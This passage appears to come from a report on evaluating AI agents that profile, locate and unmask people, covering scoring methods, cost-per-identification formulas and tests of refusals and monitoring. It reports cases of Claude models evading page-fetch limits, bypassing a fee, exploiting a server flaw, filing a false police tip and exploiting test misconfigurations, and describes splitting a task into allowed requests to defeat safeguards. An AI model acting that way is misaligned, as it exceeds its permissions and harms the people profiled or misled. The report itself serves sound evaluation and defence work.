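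Evaluators can estimate recall without a full list of facts by comparing two independent searches, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If an investigator finds 15 correct facts and an agent finds 90, including 10 of the investigator's 15, the agent's recall is roughly two thirds and the total number of facts to find is about 135. This probably overstates the agent's recall, because both searchers find the easy facts first.

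Narrower questions make recall easier to measure. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues asked agents to list the students in 50 professors' research groups, then checked their answers against the names on the professors' own web pages. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved precision and recall above 90%.

In their better-known result, an agent running GPT-4o found 570 computer science professors given only the names of ten leading universities. It found email addresses for 95.9% of them, offices for 91.2% and phone numbers for 71.4%. A task took under ten seconds and cost about two cents on average.

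The abstract describes the 95.9% as precision, but it is a success rate over several tries. Kim and colleagues asked for each professor's details five times and counted a success if any of the five answers was correct. If an agent is right with probability q on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)⁵.

An agent that was right only 47% of the time on a single try would have a 95.9% chance of being right at least once in five independent tries. Real tries are not independent, so the true single-try figure is probably higher, but we can't calculate it from the published number. Single-try accuracy matters more to a stalker, who has to work out which of five possible homes is right, than to a spammer, who can write to all five addresses.

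Most of these details were also on university pages so that people could contact the professors. The experiment shows that agents can collect contact details in bulk, but it is weak evidence of whether they can find an address that someone has tried to keep private.

### Profiles without a name

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, started from pseudonymous accounts. Their agent read the posts of 250 active Reddit users and inferred an average of 86 attributes for each. In an illustrative example, a user gives away his height by worrying about fitting into a small sports car. Fewer than 5% of the users disclosed an explicit identifier, but 56% of the inferred attributes were sensitive, such as family troubles or health.

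The researchers didn't know who these users were, so two of them read a sample of 1,000 attributes and judged whether each was correct. They accepted every attribute the agent had scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, which was 98% of the total. That shows the agent read the posts sensibly, but people also joke and lie online, and no reader can check for that from the posts alone.

Du and colleagues also tested the agent on 300 fictional users whose attributes were known. With GPT-4, accuracy ranged from 76% for income to 95% for occupation. These users had written far fewer comments, an average of 26 compared with 857, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

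For public figures on Twitter, a second copy of GPT-4 checked each attribute against the information it had about the person. Such a judge may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially when both run on the same model. Manual checks on academics and PhD students gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring.

Du and colleagues used the Twitter accounts to compare the agent's costs with a human's. The agent took about 30 seconds and $0.59 per profile, compared with roughly an hour of human work. Du and colleagues estimated that the agent was 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper.

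### Locating a photograph

A photograph can reveal the location of a home that no web page mentions. To test this in *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in six parts of California, including more than 100 posed scenes. Their phones recorded the coordinates, so they knew where each photograph was taken and didn't need to use other people's pictures. For comparison, they recruited 268 people who could search the internet but had little or no experience of working out where photographs were taken.

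A guess counted as precise if it fell within 564 metres, the radius that California's privacy law uses for "precise geolocation". People's guesses were precise for 6% of the photographs, GPT-5's for 17% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's for 20%. With three guesses per photograph, both models reached 22%.

A circle of that radius covers a square kilometre, so a precise guess may still leave many houses to search. The models also did worse on photographs of homes, where the stakes were higher. Their first guesses were precise about 11 percentage points less often for these than for photographs of people in public places. The rate fell another three points when the home scene included a person.

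Unanswered photographs lowered some scores. GPT-4o's score of 6% matched the human group's, but it gave a usable address for only 13% of the photographs, and nearly half of those addresses were precise. When Luo and colleagues reworded the request for the photographs it had not answered, it gave addresses for 74% of them and precise ones for 12%. Evaluators measuring capability have to report the answer rate alongside accuracy.

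Luo and colleagues tried to combine the two in a single score, which they call GLARE:

GLARE = 100 × [H(v) + v × log₂(A / (π × m × d))].

v is the share of photographs with a usable answer, m and d are the median and mean errors in kilometres, and A is the Earth's land area in square kilometres. H(v), which is at most 1, measures the information conveyed by whether the model answers. For a model that always answers, each halving of the search area adds 100 points. People scored 1,310 and GPT-5 scored 1,634.

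Most of those points, though, come from ruling out the rest of the world. Someone whose guesses all missed by 300 kilometres would still get about 900 points but would be no use to a stalker. The share of guesses within a fixed distance of the true location is a cruder measure, but it reflects the harm more closely.

These models are more than a year old, so the figures probably understate what current ones can do. Comparisons over time also need a fixed answer format and number of guesses, because a change in either can look like an improvement in the model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which proposes a way to alter photographs so that models can't locate them, reuses Luo and colleagues' request for three candidate addresses, but for street-view images it asks for exact coordinates.

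The evaluator should also give a separate score for reading location data hidden in image files. This is a real risk, but it is a different skill from recognising a street. Of 49 images that one version of Chen and colleagues' agent collected, seven still carried hidden data such as the camera model, and these data sometimes included a location.

### Right, wrong and somebody else's

Marking each fact only as right or wrong leaves out the cause of an error, which an evaluator needs to know. *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, by Lin, Pi and colleagues, describes an agent that starts from a name alone, which the researchers tested on themselves. They identify namesakes, old affiliations and duplicate entries as common sources of error. The agent keeps every page it retrieves, so a checker can trace whether a mistake began in the search, the reading or the final write-up.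 The paper reports no error rates, but its categories suggest a marking scheme that also records the type of error.

| What the checker finds | How to count it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and current | Correct | An attacker can use it |
| Correct once, now out of date | Separately | An old address may lead to relatives or to a new tenant |
| True of a namesake | Wrong, with a flag | It exposes a bystander |
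| No source supports it | Wrong | The agent may have made it up |
| Repeats another entry | Not at all | It inflates the total |
| Public, but not in the profile | Missed | Recall depends on it |

Namesake errors tend to come in groups, because an agent that mistakes a stranger's page for the target's may go on to collect that stranger's employer, relatives and address. Nine perfect profiles and one of entirely the wrong person average 90% accuracy, and so do ten profiles that each get one fact in ten slightly wrong. An angry user gets a complete file on a bystander only in the first case. Evaluators should therefore report how many profiles contain a namesake's details, as well as the share of facts that are wrong.

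In their survey, Palmieri and colleagues found that more than twenty studies named made-up facts as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete OSINT system produced them. That study reported a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce.

A large total is also of little use if most of the facts are wrong. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, Meta AI's research tool returned 18 facts per person, more than the PhD students did, but fewer than 1% were correct.

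### One address and fifty publications

Counting correct facts gives a home address the same weight as the title of a conference paper. Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how sensitive different kinds of information would be if a stranger had it. Health and finances averaged 7.0, location 6.9, and accomplishments, which include publications, 3.1.

Weighting each fact by its rating seems the obvious remedy, but it doesn't work.

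| Profile | Correct facts | Sum of ratings | Average rating | Home address found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty publications | 50 | 155 | 3.1 | No |
| One home address | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | Yes |
| Both | 51 | 161.9 | 3.2 | Yes |

The sum for fifty publications is more than twenty times the sum for the address. To reverse that ranking, the address would need over fifty times the weight of a publication, which no seven-point scale allows. The average wrongly places the third profile far below the second, though the third contains the same address and more.

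Du and colleagues scored each kind of attribute for sensitivity and for how easily it could identify someone, then averaged each score across the attributes a Reddit user revealed. Users with high averages on one score tended to have low averages on the other, and the researchers concluded that people who share sensitive details avoid identifying ones. Averaging alone could produce some of that pattern. If most attributes are sensitive or identifying but not both, a larger share of one kind means a smaller share of the other, and a user who revealed many of both kinds would look moderate on each score.

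Broad categories are also a problem. Chen and colleagues' location category covers current location, home address and past addresses, so the name of a city would get the same weight of 6.9 as an exact home address. The weight should also depend on the person, since a professor's office address is already on the university website, while revealing the address of someone in a refuge could get them killed.

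A short checklist for each kind of harm avoids most of this. For stalking, it might contain the current home address, the daily routine and the names of close relatives. The evaluator records whether the agent found each item, whether the answer was correct and whether the agent presented any false alternatives with equal confidence. The total number of facts can go in a footnote.

### Volunteers, invented people or the live web

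Consenting subjects can confirm details nobody else could, like the café-goer's weekly journey. They can also benefit from taking part, as Chen and colleagues helped some volunteers ask websites to delete information, with some success. But half of the subjects were computer scientists with long public records, and people in hiding rarely volunteer for research. An evaluator studying stalking could recruit people who have recently moved and keep their address unlisted, show them the results first and let them withdraw. Their consent doesn't cover the relatives and colleagues who turn up in the profile, so the evaluator should delete those people's details after scoring.

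The most realistic test has the agent search the live web for information about volunteers, but the agent may do more than read pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. In another case, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

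On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October.

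A profiling agent has many chances to do something similar, such as messaging the target's employer through a contact form or filing a records request in someone else's name. Getting around a fee would also spoil the measurement, because data on sale count as OSINT only if the searcher pays for them. The agent would get credit for facts outside the test, and the recorded cost of the search would omit the fee.

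*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Under that rule, a profiling test needs a saved copy of the web.

The copy could contain real pages about volunteers or invented pages about fictional people. With fictional people, the evaluator knows every fact in advance and can measure recall exactly. The evaluator can also plant a namesake, an old address or a false rumour and test whether it misleads the agent. In a similar test, Du and colleagues replaced a tenth of each fictional user's comments with other people's, and accuracy fell only slightly.

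Planted traps would also fill a gap in existing research. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested OSINT agents only in benign conditions and that the field has no open benchmark for comparing them. In a partial exception, Chen and colleagues inserted decoy instructions and false data into the pages their agent read, but these worked at most 0.23% of the time.

An invented web will be smaller and tidier than the real one, so finding things in it is easier. It also has to be isolated from the real internet, because an agent that gained access could profile real people who share the invented names. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company's models used various misconfigurations in its test environments, though none of these compromised outside systems. The company now runs a classifier that stops a task if a model unexpectedly gets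 internet access.

The most workable design is probably to take the main scores from a sealed web and then run a small, supervised test on the live web with volunteers. If the agent finds 80% of the planted addresses but only 20% of the volunteers' addresses, the sealed web was too easy, and the evaluator should not use its scores to estimate how many real people the agent could find.

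## From test scores to cost, scale and a verdict

An accuracy score does not show how much time or money an attacker spends to get a correct answer. On Wen and Li's fictional interviews, GPT-5.6 Terra with its reasoning switched off and GPT-5 Mini at high effort each identified about 39% of the speakers. Terra read about 16,000 tokens per interview and took 13 seconds, while GPT-5 Mini read about 147,000 and took 127 seconds. The two models have different prices per token, so the gap in dollars may be smaller or larger than the gap in tokens, but the difference would matter to someone with 10,000 transcripts to process.

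### The cost of a correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the average cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in four costs $4 per correct answer, and a model that never succeeds has an infinite cost. The paper compares this with the price of hiring a qualified expert, who is assumed to be nearly always right. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix software and prove the fix correct, similarly reports the number of tokens a model reads both per attempt and per problem solved.

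This approach needs a few changes before it can be applied to looking people up. Erol and colleagues treat every retry as another chance of success, but an account with too few clues stays unidentified however often the agent tries. The cost therefore has to be an average over many targets, not the price of eventually finding a particular one. Many searches for a person also have no answer, unlike benchmark questions. And an attacker has no answer key, so he must check the names he gets or risk acting on wrong ones.

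The cost per correct identification is the total spent on a batch of searches, including the failed ones and the checking of every name, divided by the number of correct names. If c is the cost of one query, v the cost of checking one name, π the base rate and T the recall, then

cost per correct identification = c / (πT) + v / precision.

The first term is the total cost of the queries divided by the number of correct names. The second is the total cost of the checks divided by the same number. At 50% precision, the attacker checks two names for every correct one. The formula assumes that a check always shows whether a name is correct.

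Some attacks also have a set-up cost. Carlini and colleagues, writing about software attacks, subtract the one-off cost of developing an attack from its total proceeds. Matching people against 89,000 forum accounts has a set-up cost because somebody must first summarise every account. If each summary cost one cent, the total would be $890, or about 90 cents per target if spread over 987 targets. Someone looking for a single person would pay the full $890. An agent that searches the open web avoids most of this expense.

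The result also depends on what the evaluator counts. At $50 an hour, the PhD students in Chen and colleagues' study spent about $15 worth of time on each person. The agent cost up to $3 per person, which makes a profile about five times cheaper. It also found nearly six times as many correct facts, which makes each correct fact about 29 times cheaper. The agent therefore passes Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule if the evaluator counts facts, but not if the evaluator counts profiles. The evaluator should instead measure the cost of finding an address, because that is what a stalker needs.

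### When most searches have no answer

In most published tests, every target has a match to find. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for adjusting the results to a world where many don't. Let M be the share of matchable queries for which the agent returns a wrong name, and F the share of unmatchable queries for which it returns any name at all. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

The evaluator measures T and M on people in the candidate pool and F on people outside it. None of the three depends on the base rate, so the evaluator can calculate the precision at any base rate from one set of measurements.

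A hypothetical agent has T = 0.45, M = 0.03 and F = 0.02, and costs $2.50 per query. For comparison, an investigator with the same accuracy spends three hours on each query at $50 an hour. The costs below exclude checking.

| Result of 10,000 queries | Every target has a match (π = 1) | One target in 100 has a match (π = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct names | 4,500 | 45 |
| Wrong names | 300 | 201 |
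| Precision | 94% | 18% |
| Agent's cost per correct name | $5.56 | $556 |
| Investigator's cost per correct name | $333 | $33,333 |

The investigator is 60 times dearer at both base rates, because a low base rate adds the same proportion of fruitless searches to both bills. The agent therefore meets the tenfold rule twice, by the same margin, although a correct name costs a hundred times more in one case than in the other. (If the evaluator assumed, as Erol and colleagues do, that the expert is always right, the ratio at π = 1 would be 27.)

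Who benefits from the saving depends on the base rate, the share of targets who have a match. Suppose a harasser would pay $50 for each correct name and a company that wants to unmask its critics would pay $1,000. If every target has a match, the agent makes names affordable for the harasser, while the company could already afford the investigator. If one target in 100 has a match, the harasser can't afford either, but the company can now afford names that were too expensive with the investigator.

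Checking names narrows the cost ratio between agent and investigator. If both spend half an hour, or $25, checking each name, a correct name at π = 1 costs $32 with the agent and $360 with the investigator, a ratio of 11. If a check takes an hour, the ratio is 6.6, which is below ten. At π = 0.01, the ratio is still about 40, because fruitless searches cost far more than the checks.

Low base rates have long been a problem for fraudsters. Herley showed in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that as viable victims become rarer, the share of them that a fraudster can attack at a profit falls sharply. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) simulated fraud in which some of the fraudsters' contacts were AI agents posing as victims. The fraudsters' average earnings turned negative at some point after these decoys passed 55% of contacts, because they met fewer real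 victims. Their success rate with real victims stayed near 50% over most of the range.

An attacker can respond by accepting only the agent's most confident answers. Suppose that at π = 0.01 this lowers T to 0.30, M to 0.01 and F to 0.001. Precision rises from 18% to 73%, but the cost of queries per correct name also rises, from $556 to $833. The stricter threshold saves money only if checking a name costs more than about $68. Because the cheapest threshold depends on the cost of checking, an evaluator should calculate the cost at several thresholds and report the lowest.

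These averages fit someone working through a list. A person after one particular critic spends $2.50 and either gets the right name or doesn't. The chance of success, p in the earlier break-even condition, is now πT, or 0.45%, so the search is worth the money only if the name is worth more than $556 to that person. But few people would do that calculation, and hardly anyone knows the base rate, so the price of one attempt is probably a better guide to how many will try. If 10,000 angry people each spent $2.50, they would correctly expose 45 critics and make 201 false accusations.

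### How far to trust the scaling results

Lermen and colleagues extended the recall trend from their LinkedIn test to pools larger than the 89,000 accounts they had measured.

| Candidate pool | Recall at 90% precision, search and reasoning | Recall at 90% precision, search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (projected) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
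| 100 million (projected) | 27.4% | 0% |

With reasoning, each tenfold increase in the candidate pool lowers the share of correct names by about nine percentage points. At a fixed price per query, going from 1,000 candidates to 89,000 raises the cost of each correct name by about a quarter. That increase is small compared with the hundredfold change due to the base rate in the invented case.

The projections assume that recall falls by the same amount each time the pool grows tenfold. Rocher and colleagues found that simple curves like this can badly overestimate or underestimate success in large populations. Their own formula did better, but for matching by machine learning it was still typically off by 10 percentage points for a pool ten times larger, 18 points for one a hundred times larger and 23 points for one a thousand times larger, where picking a number at random was off by 29. They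 were predicting how often a method is right when it always guesses, so their errors don't transfer exactly to recall at a fixed precision. Still, the figure for 1 million accounts, about 11 times beyond the data, is a rough estimate, and the one for 100 million is not much better than a guess.

*Expanding the attack surface* is more confident. It tested a method of identifying people from location and shopping records and found that accuracy fell slowly as the dataset grew, following a logarithmic curve almost perfectly. It concluded that accuracy would stay high in most practical settings. That may be right for those records, but a close fit within the measured range is weak evidence about datasets a thousand times larger.

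Lermen and colleagues' result for low base rates needs even more care. They report that when only one query in 10,000 has a match, the attack still finds about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision. This result comes from the test on split Reddit histories, which had 10,000 candidates, 5,000 queries with a match and 5,000 without. A single name returned for one of the unmatchable queries would have made F 0.02% and cut precision to about 4%, so the reported 90% implies that the attack returned no names for those queries.

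Finding roughly 450 people without one such false name is impressive. But zero false names in 5,000 unmatchable queries is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%, at which precision would be 1.5%. To confirm 90% precision at the same base rate, the researchers would have needed about three million unmatchable queries without a false name. They acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

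F matters most at low base rates, and few tests measure it. In the invented case at π = 0.01, reducing M to zero would barely change the precision, while cutting F by 90% would raise it from 18% to 66%. All 338 Hacker News users in the open-web test had an identity to find, so nobody can convert that test's 90% precision to another base rate. If the agent named somebody for 7% of unmatchable accounts, the same rate at which it misnamed matchable ones, precision at a base rate of 10% would be just under half. An evaluator can measure F by removing the right person from the candidate pool or, on the open web, by describing people who don't exist.

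No one knows the base rate for real anonymous accounts. Wen and Li's run on 1,250 real interviews gives a rough idea. It produced 43 matches that held up on repetition, or one for every 29 interviews. At $2.50 per query, each match would cost about $73 before the repeat runs. That is between the $5.56 and $556 in the invented case.

### People the agent names wrongly

In the cost formula, a wrong name is only an expense for the attacker, but it can be far worse for the person named. *He shares a name with a Cornell rape suspect* (Wallack, Nover and Waldvogel, 2026) describes a graduate student at another university who shared a first and last name with one of seven men accused in a lawsuit. Strangers found his phone number and sent him abuse, put his face in angry videos, and threatened his friends and family. The Straits Times' *Online ‘witch hunt’ sweeps up Asians misidentified as Cornell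 rape accused* (2026) reports that an Indonesian man with the same name also had to deny any involvement. Both articles blame online sleuths, so they are evidence of the harm a wrong name can do, but not of how often an AI agent produces one.

An attacker who checks the names will catch many of these mistakes, but one who publishes them immediately will harm the people wrongly named. In the invented case, lowering the base rate from 100% to 1% removes 99% of the correct names but only a third of the wrong ones, leaving more than four false accusations for every true one. An evaluator who concluded from the 18% precision that the agent was too inaccurate to be dangerous would overlook most of the people it could hurt.

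The agent's stated confidence can help filter out mistakes. In six of Wen and Li's set-ups, keeping only the names the model marked as high or very high confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. But the labels don't mean the same thing in every model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97% of the "very high" names were right, compared with 44% of the "high" ones. Every interview in that test had a real person behind it, so the test doesn't show how well the filter works when there is nobody to find. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer, that answer was a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

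Evaluators should therefore report the number of wrong names per correct name as a separate measure of harm. The severity depends on the actor. A fraudster's email with the wrong person's details will mostly go unanswered, but someone falsely named as the author of an anonymous attack on their employer may lose their job.

### What to report

The table shows what a reader needs to check a verdict or redo it with other assumptions. In the example, a harasser wants to expose anonymous members of a professional forum. The example again uses the invented agent and assumes that half of the members can be matched to a public page under their own name.

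| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Actor and purpose | A harasser exposing anonymous forum members |
| Result that counts | The member's correct full name |
| Comparison arm | Skilled investigator without AI, three hours per account at $50 an hour, 2026 |
| Error rates, with counts | T = 450 of 1,000; M = 30 of 1,000; F = 20 of 1,000 |
| Base rate assumed in use | 50%, with results for 1% and 100% alongside |
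| Cost per query | $2.50, with token counts, prices and their date |
| Set-up cost | None |
| Cost per correct name, unchecked | Agent $11, investigator $667 |
| Cost per correct name, with half-hour checks | Agent $39, investigator $694 |
| Wrong names per 100 correct | 11 |

The counts matter because an F of zero means much less after 100 queries than after 100,000. Token counts are more useful than running times because, as *SWE-Proof* notes, running times depend on the computer and on how many tests share it. Token counts also vary, though. In *SWE-Proof*, the average number of tokens read differed by up to 22% between repetitions of the same test, so a single run is not enough to support a ratio close to ten.

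### A decision rule

Relative cost works best as a screen. If the agent produces the same result for at most a tenth of the comparison arm's cost, the evaluator should look further. A smaller saving still deserves a look when a known actor could afford the agent but not the comparison arm.

The evaluator then compares the cost with the actor's gain. Let C₀ and C₁ be the cost per correct identification without and with the agent, r the further cost of turning an identification into harm, and G what the actor gains on average from a correct one. The agent makes new attacks worthwhile when

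C₁ + r < G < C₀ + r.

For actors who aren't after money, G can be the most they would be willing to spend.

Some obstacles remain however cheap lookup becomes, such as the risk of arrest or a skill the actor lacks. If one of these would still stop the actor, cheaper lookup has not added the harm. The last consideration is severity, which depends on how badly each victim would suffer, including people the agent wrongly names, and how many victims the actor could reach on their budget. Serious harm to individuals is enough, even though it is well below the minimum severity that developers set, because a finding under this rule calls only for publication and a test of the safeguards.

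Cheaper lookup counts as a new dangerous capability if the actor's gain is more than the lookup costs with AI but less than it costs without AI, no other obstacle would stop the actor, and the harm is serious. The table applies this test to the forum harasser and to a fraudster who wants to identify the owners of anonymous accounts and cheat them.

| Consideration | Harasser on a professional forum (π = 0.5) | Fraudster with random anonymous accounts (π = 0.01) |
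|---|---|---|
| Relative cost | 60 times cheaper | 60 times cheaper |
| Cost against gain | A name costs $11, down from $667, and the harasser would pay $100 | A name costs $556, down from $33,333, and a fraud brings in $136 |
| Remaining obstacles | Almost none, since publishing a name is free | Persuading the victim to pay and moving the money |
| Severity | Exposure that nobody can undo, plus 11 people wrongly named per 100 exposed | A loss of $136 per victim |
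| Verdict | Counts | Does not count |

With $1,000, the harasser could search for 400 members, expose about 90 and wrongly name 10. For the same money, an investigator would run fewer than seven searches and find one or two names. The verdict doesn't depend on the base rate being exactly 50%, because if the harasser skips checking, a name costs less than $100 as long as more than about 6% of the members can be found.

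The fraudster would lose $420 on each name even if every victim paid. The fraudster would break even if a query cost 61 cents instead of $2.50, and the price could fall that far quickly. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer to complex quantitative problems halved every few months in the year to February 2025, and reaching 61 cents would take just over two halvings. If only one victim in ten paid, the price would have to fall to six cents. The fraudster could also switch to a forum where more members can be found. An evaluator who reports that a case fails should therefore publish the price and the base rate at which it would pass, and repeat the test when either is close to being reached.

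## Testing refusals and monitoring

The harasser in the last example got names for $11 each because the agent cooperated. A deployed agent might refuse the first search, or the company running it might close the harasser's account after the tenth. If an agent makes lookup dangerously cheap, evaluators should therefore also test the deployed system, with its refusals, filters and monitoring switched on.

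### What developers publish

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the risks and test results of an agent that searches the web and writes reports. It warns that facts which reveal little on their own can combine into "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life. OpenAI had already trained its models not to give out a private person's home address, even if the address was online. For deep research, it also updated its rules on personal data, added a blocklist and monitored for abuse after release.

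OpenAI tested how well the agent followed those rules on 200 computer-generated prompts and 55 that its staff created by hand. A set that small can miss rare failures, since an agent that passed all 255 could still fail on about 1% of similar prompts.

That test measured whether the agent followed the rules, and the card has no matching test of how well it finds private people. The closest is PersonQA, which uses 18 categories of facts about people to measure how often a model makes things up. OpenAI found that PersonQA overstated the agent's errors, because some of the agent's answers were more up to date than the answer key.

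The tracking and surveillance tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 span whole conversations. Policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic had substantially revised these tests, so the scores may differ from those in earlier cards. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 broadly comparable to its predecessor across all its harmful-request tests. In one surveillance conversation, Sonnet 5 designed a scheme for profiling people but declined to apply it to social media posts.

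In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on tracking and surveillance when tested without a system prompt (a product's standing instructions to its model). Fable 5.1 is the same model with more safeguards around it. Anthropic's new tests on influence operations include requests to profile dissidents and activists. The tests cover 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and partial help counts as a failure.

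Anthropic also publishes results for single requests. These combine 16 policy areas, including drugs and explosives, so they are not specific to lookup.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely, on claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
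| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |

Anthropic ran these tests without the filters and monitoring it uses in its products, so the whole deployed system should do better.

For hacking, Anthropic reports results with and without safeguards. Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the software flaws in the CyberGym benchmark with safeguards off and scored zero with its default safeguards on. The Sonnet 5 card lists a test of general web research but none of finding or profiling people. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model that refuses to give a stranger's address could have found it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its newest release, reflects the same priorities and describes Fable's strong safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology.

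### Home addresses

In December 2025, the technology site Futurism ran a small test of both refusal and ability by giving the chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them and work addresses for four others, according to *Dear Chatbots*, an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) (Sherman, 2026).

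Sherman then asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four declined. Sherman hadn't named anyone, so the chatbots had no address to withhold, and their refusals are weak evidence of what they would do with a real name. The follow-up question, about where else to look, was more informative. Gemini named several people-search sites, while ChatGPT described the kinds of places where addresses appear and named sites only when asked again. Sherman argues that Gemini's answer makes it easier to locate someone because it saves the user a step.

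Sherman wants chatbots to stop giving out strangers' home addresses and to stop explaining how to find them elsewhere. Sherman also wants AI companies to stop lobbying for the right to scrape and digitise public records, but doesn't expect them to agree, because their business depends on scraping.

The second proposal is the hardest to defend. Sherman concedes that a search engine would lead the same user to the same sites, and blames the data brokers for selling addresses at all. Naming a people-search site might save a stalker only a minute. A list of these sites also helps people who want to remove their own addresses from them, so refusing to provide it would make removal harder. These objections are much weaker against the first proposal when the agent pieces together an address that no broker sells, because the agent has then carried out most of the investigation.

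Sherman's point about saved steps suggests scoring refusals by how much of the lookup time they leave in place. Suppose an address takes six hours to find without AI. If the agent refuses at the start, the user still has six hours of work to do. If it identifies the street but withholds the house number, the user may need only another 20 minutes. Pass-or-fail scoring would count both as refusals, even though the agent cut the search time by 94% in the second case.

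Anthropic found a similar pattern in Fable 5.1's answers about drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then provide closely related practical details. Anthropic counted many of these answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use.

### The same request from two people

A court official delivering legal papers and a stalker can ask for the same address in the same words. A model given only those words has to treat both requests alike. To test whether a model uses context when a request includes it, evaluators can write pairs of requests that differ only in their stated purpose. The figures below are invented.

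| System | Abusive requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses almost everything | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
| Responds to context | 85% | 10% | 75 points |

An evaluator who reported only abusive requests would rank the first system higher, though it barely distinguishes between the two kinds of user.

Each pair also needs a third version, in which the abusive user gives the legitimate user's reason. Its text is identical to the legitimate request, so no model can tell the two apart from that message alone. Protection has to come from what the user does later, from checks on the user's identity, or from rules about what the agent will tell any user.

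Anthropic's hacking safeguards use the type of code as a partial substitute for knowing the user's intent. They let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be working from. Requests to find a person rarely contain a similar clue about intent. Anthropic also exempts approved security professionals from some blocks. A developer could do the same for investigators and reporters, though a newspaper might not want to register with an AI company to investigate someone.

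False refusals matter because legitimate requests probably far outnumber abusive ones. Suppose a system receives a million requests about people, of which 1,000 are abusive. At the claude.ai rates in the earlier table, Sonnet 5 would stop 992 of the abusive requests and refuse about 15,400 legitimate ones, or more than 15 for each abusive request stopped. Fable 5.1 would stop 995 and refuse about 3,400 legitimate ones. Both would probably make more mistakes on real lookups, because Anthropic's testers chose requests they could clearly label as harmful or harmless.

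### Whole sessions and whole accounts

The answers to a series of questions about someone's job, neighbourhood and habits can together reveal where to find them, even if each question looks harmless. A test that scores each request separately would miss this.

Hacking tests show how dividing a task into smaller requests can defeat a safeguard. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get forbidden help from Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, its testers divided a task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow and didn't tell the model their overall aim. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Four of the ten sessions led to a working attack, and in each of those a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Lookup may be even easier to divide, because each fact is useful by itself.

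A model can also make mistakes in judgement within one conversation. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set. In the hacking tests for the June card, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 more often helped step by step until a request was clearly harmful, while Sonnet 5 tended to ask about the purpose earlier. Evaluators should therefore record whether and when the system stopped helping.

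Anthropic's automated attacker for hacking tests could be adapted to test refusals and monitoring in lookup tasks. The attacker is a model without safeguards that can call the tested system up to 400 times and return to an earlier point whenever it is blocked. A program then checks whether it reached its goal. For lookup, the goal could be to find the address of an invented person in a sealed copy of the web. The evaluator should also run legitimate sessions of similar length, such as a reporter researching a company director, to count how often the system wrongly intervenes.

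Testers should then spread the same goal over several conversations and days to see whether the company's monitoring connects the conversations. A monitor that flags an account a day after the agent has found an address can prevent only later lookups, so a useful score is the number of addresses the user obtained before losing access.

Monitoring also puts privacy at risk. A company can connect the conversations only by keeping records of whom its customers have searched for, and those records could expose a reporter's investigation or a victim's plans to leave. Anthropic uses a language model to grade samples of real hacking-related traffic, with a method that the company says preserves users' privacy. Even perfect monitoring by one company would miss any part of the search that the user does with another company's model.

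### Volume limits

A company can restore some of the lost lookup cost by limiting how many people each account may look up. If an account costs A to obtain, in money and trouble, and allows n lookups before it reaches the limit, each lookup effectively costs

c + A / n.

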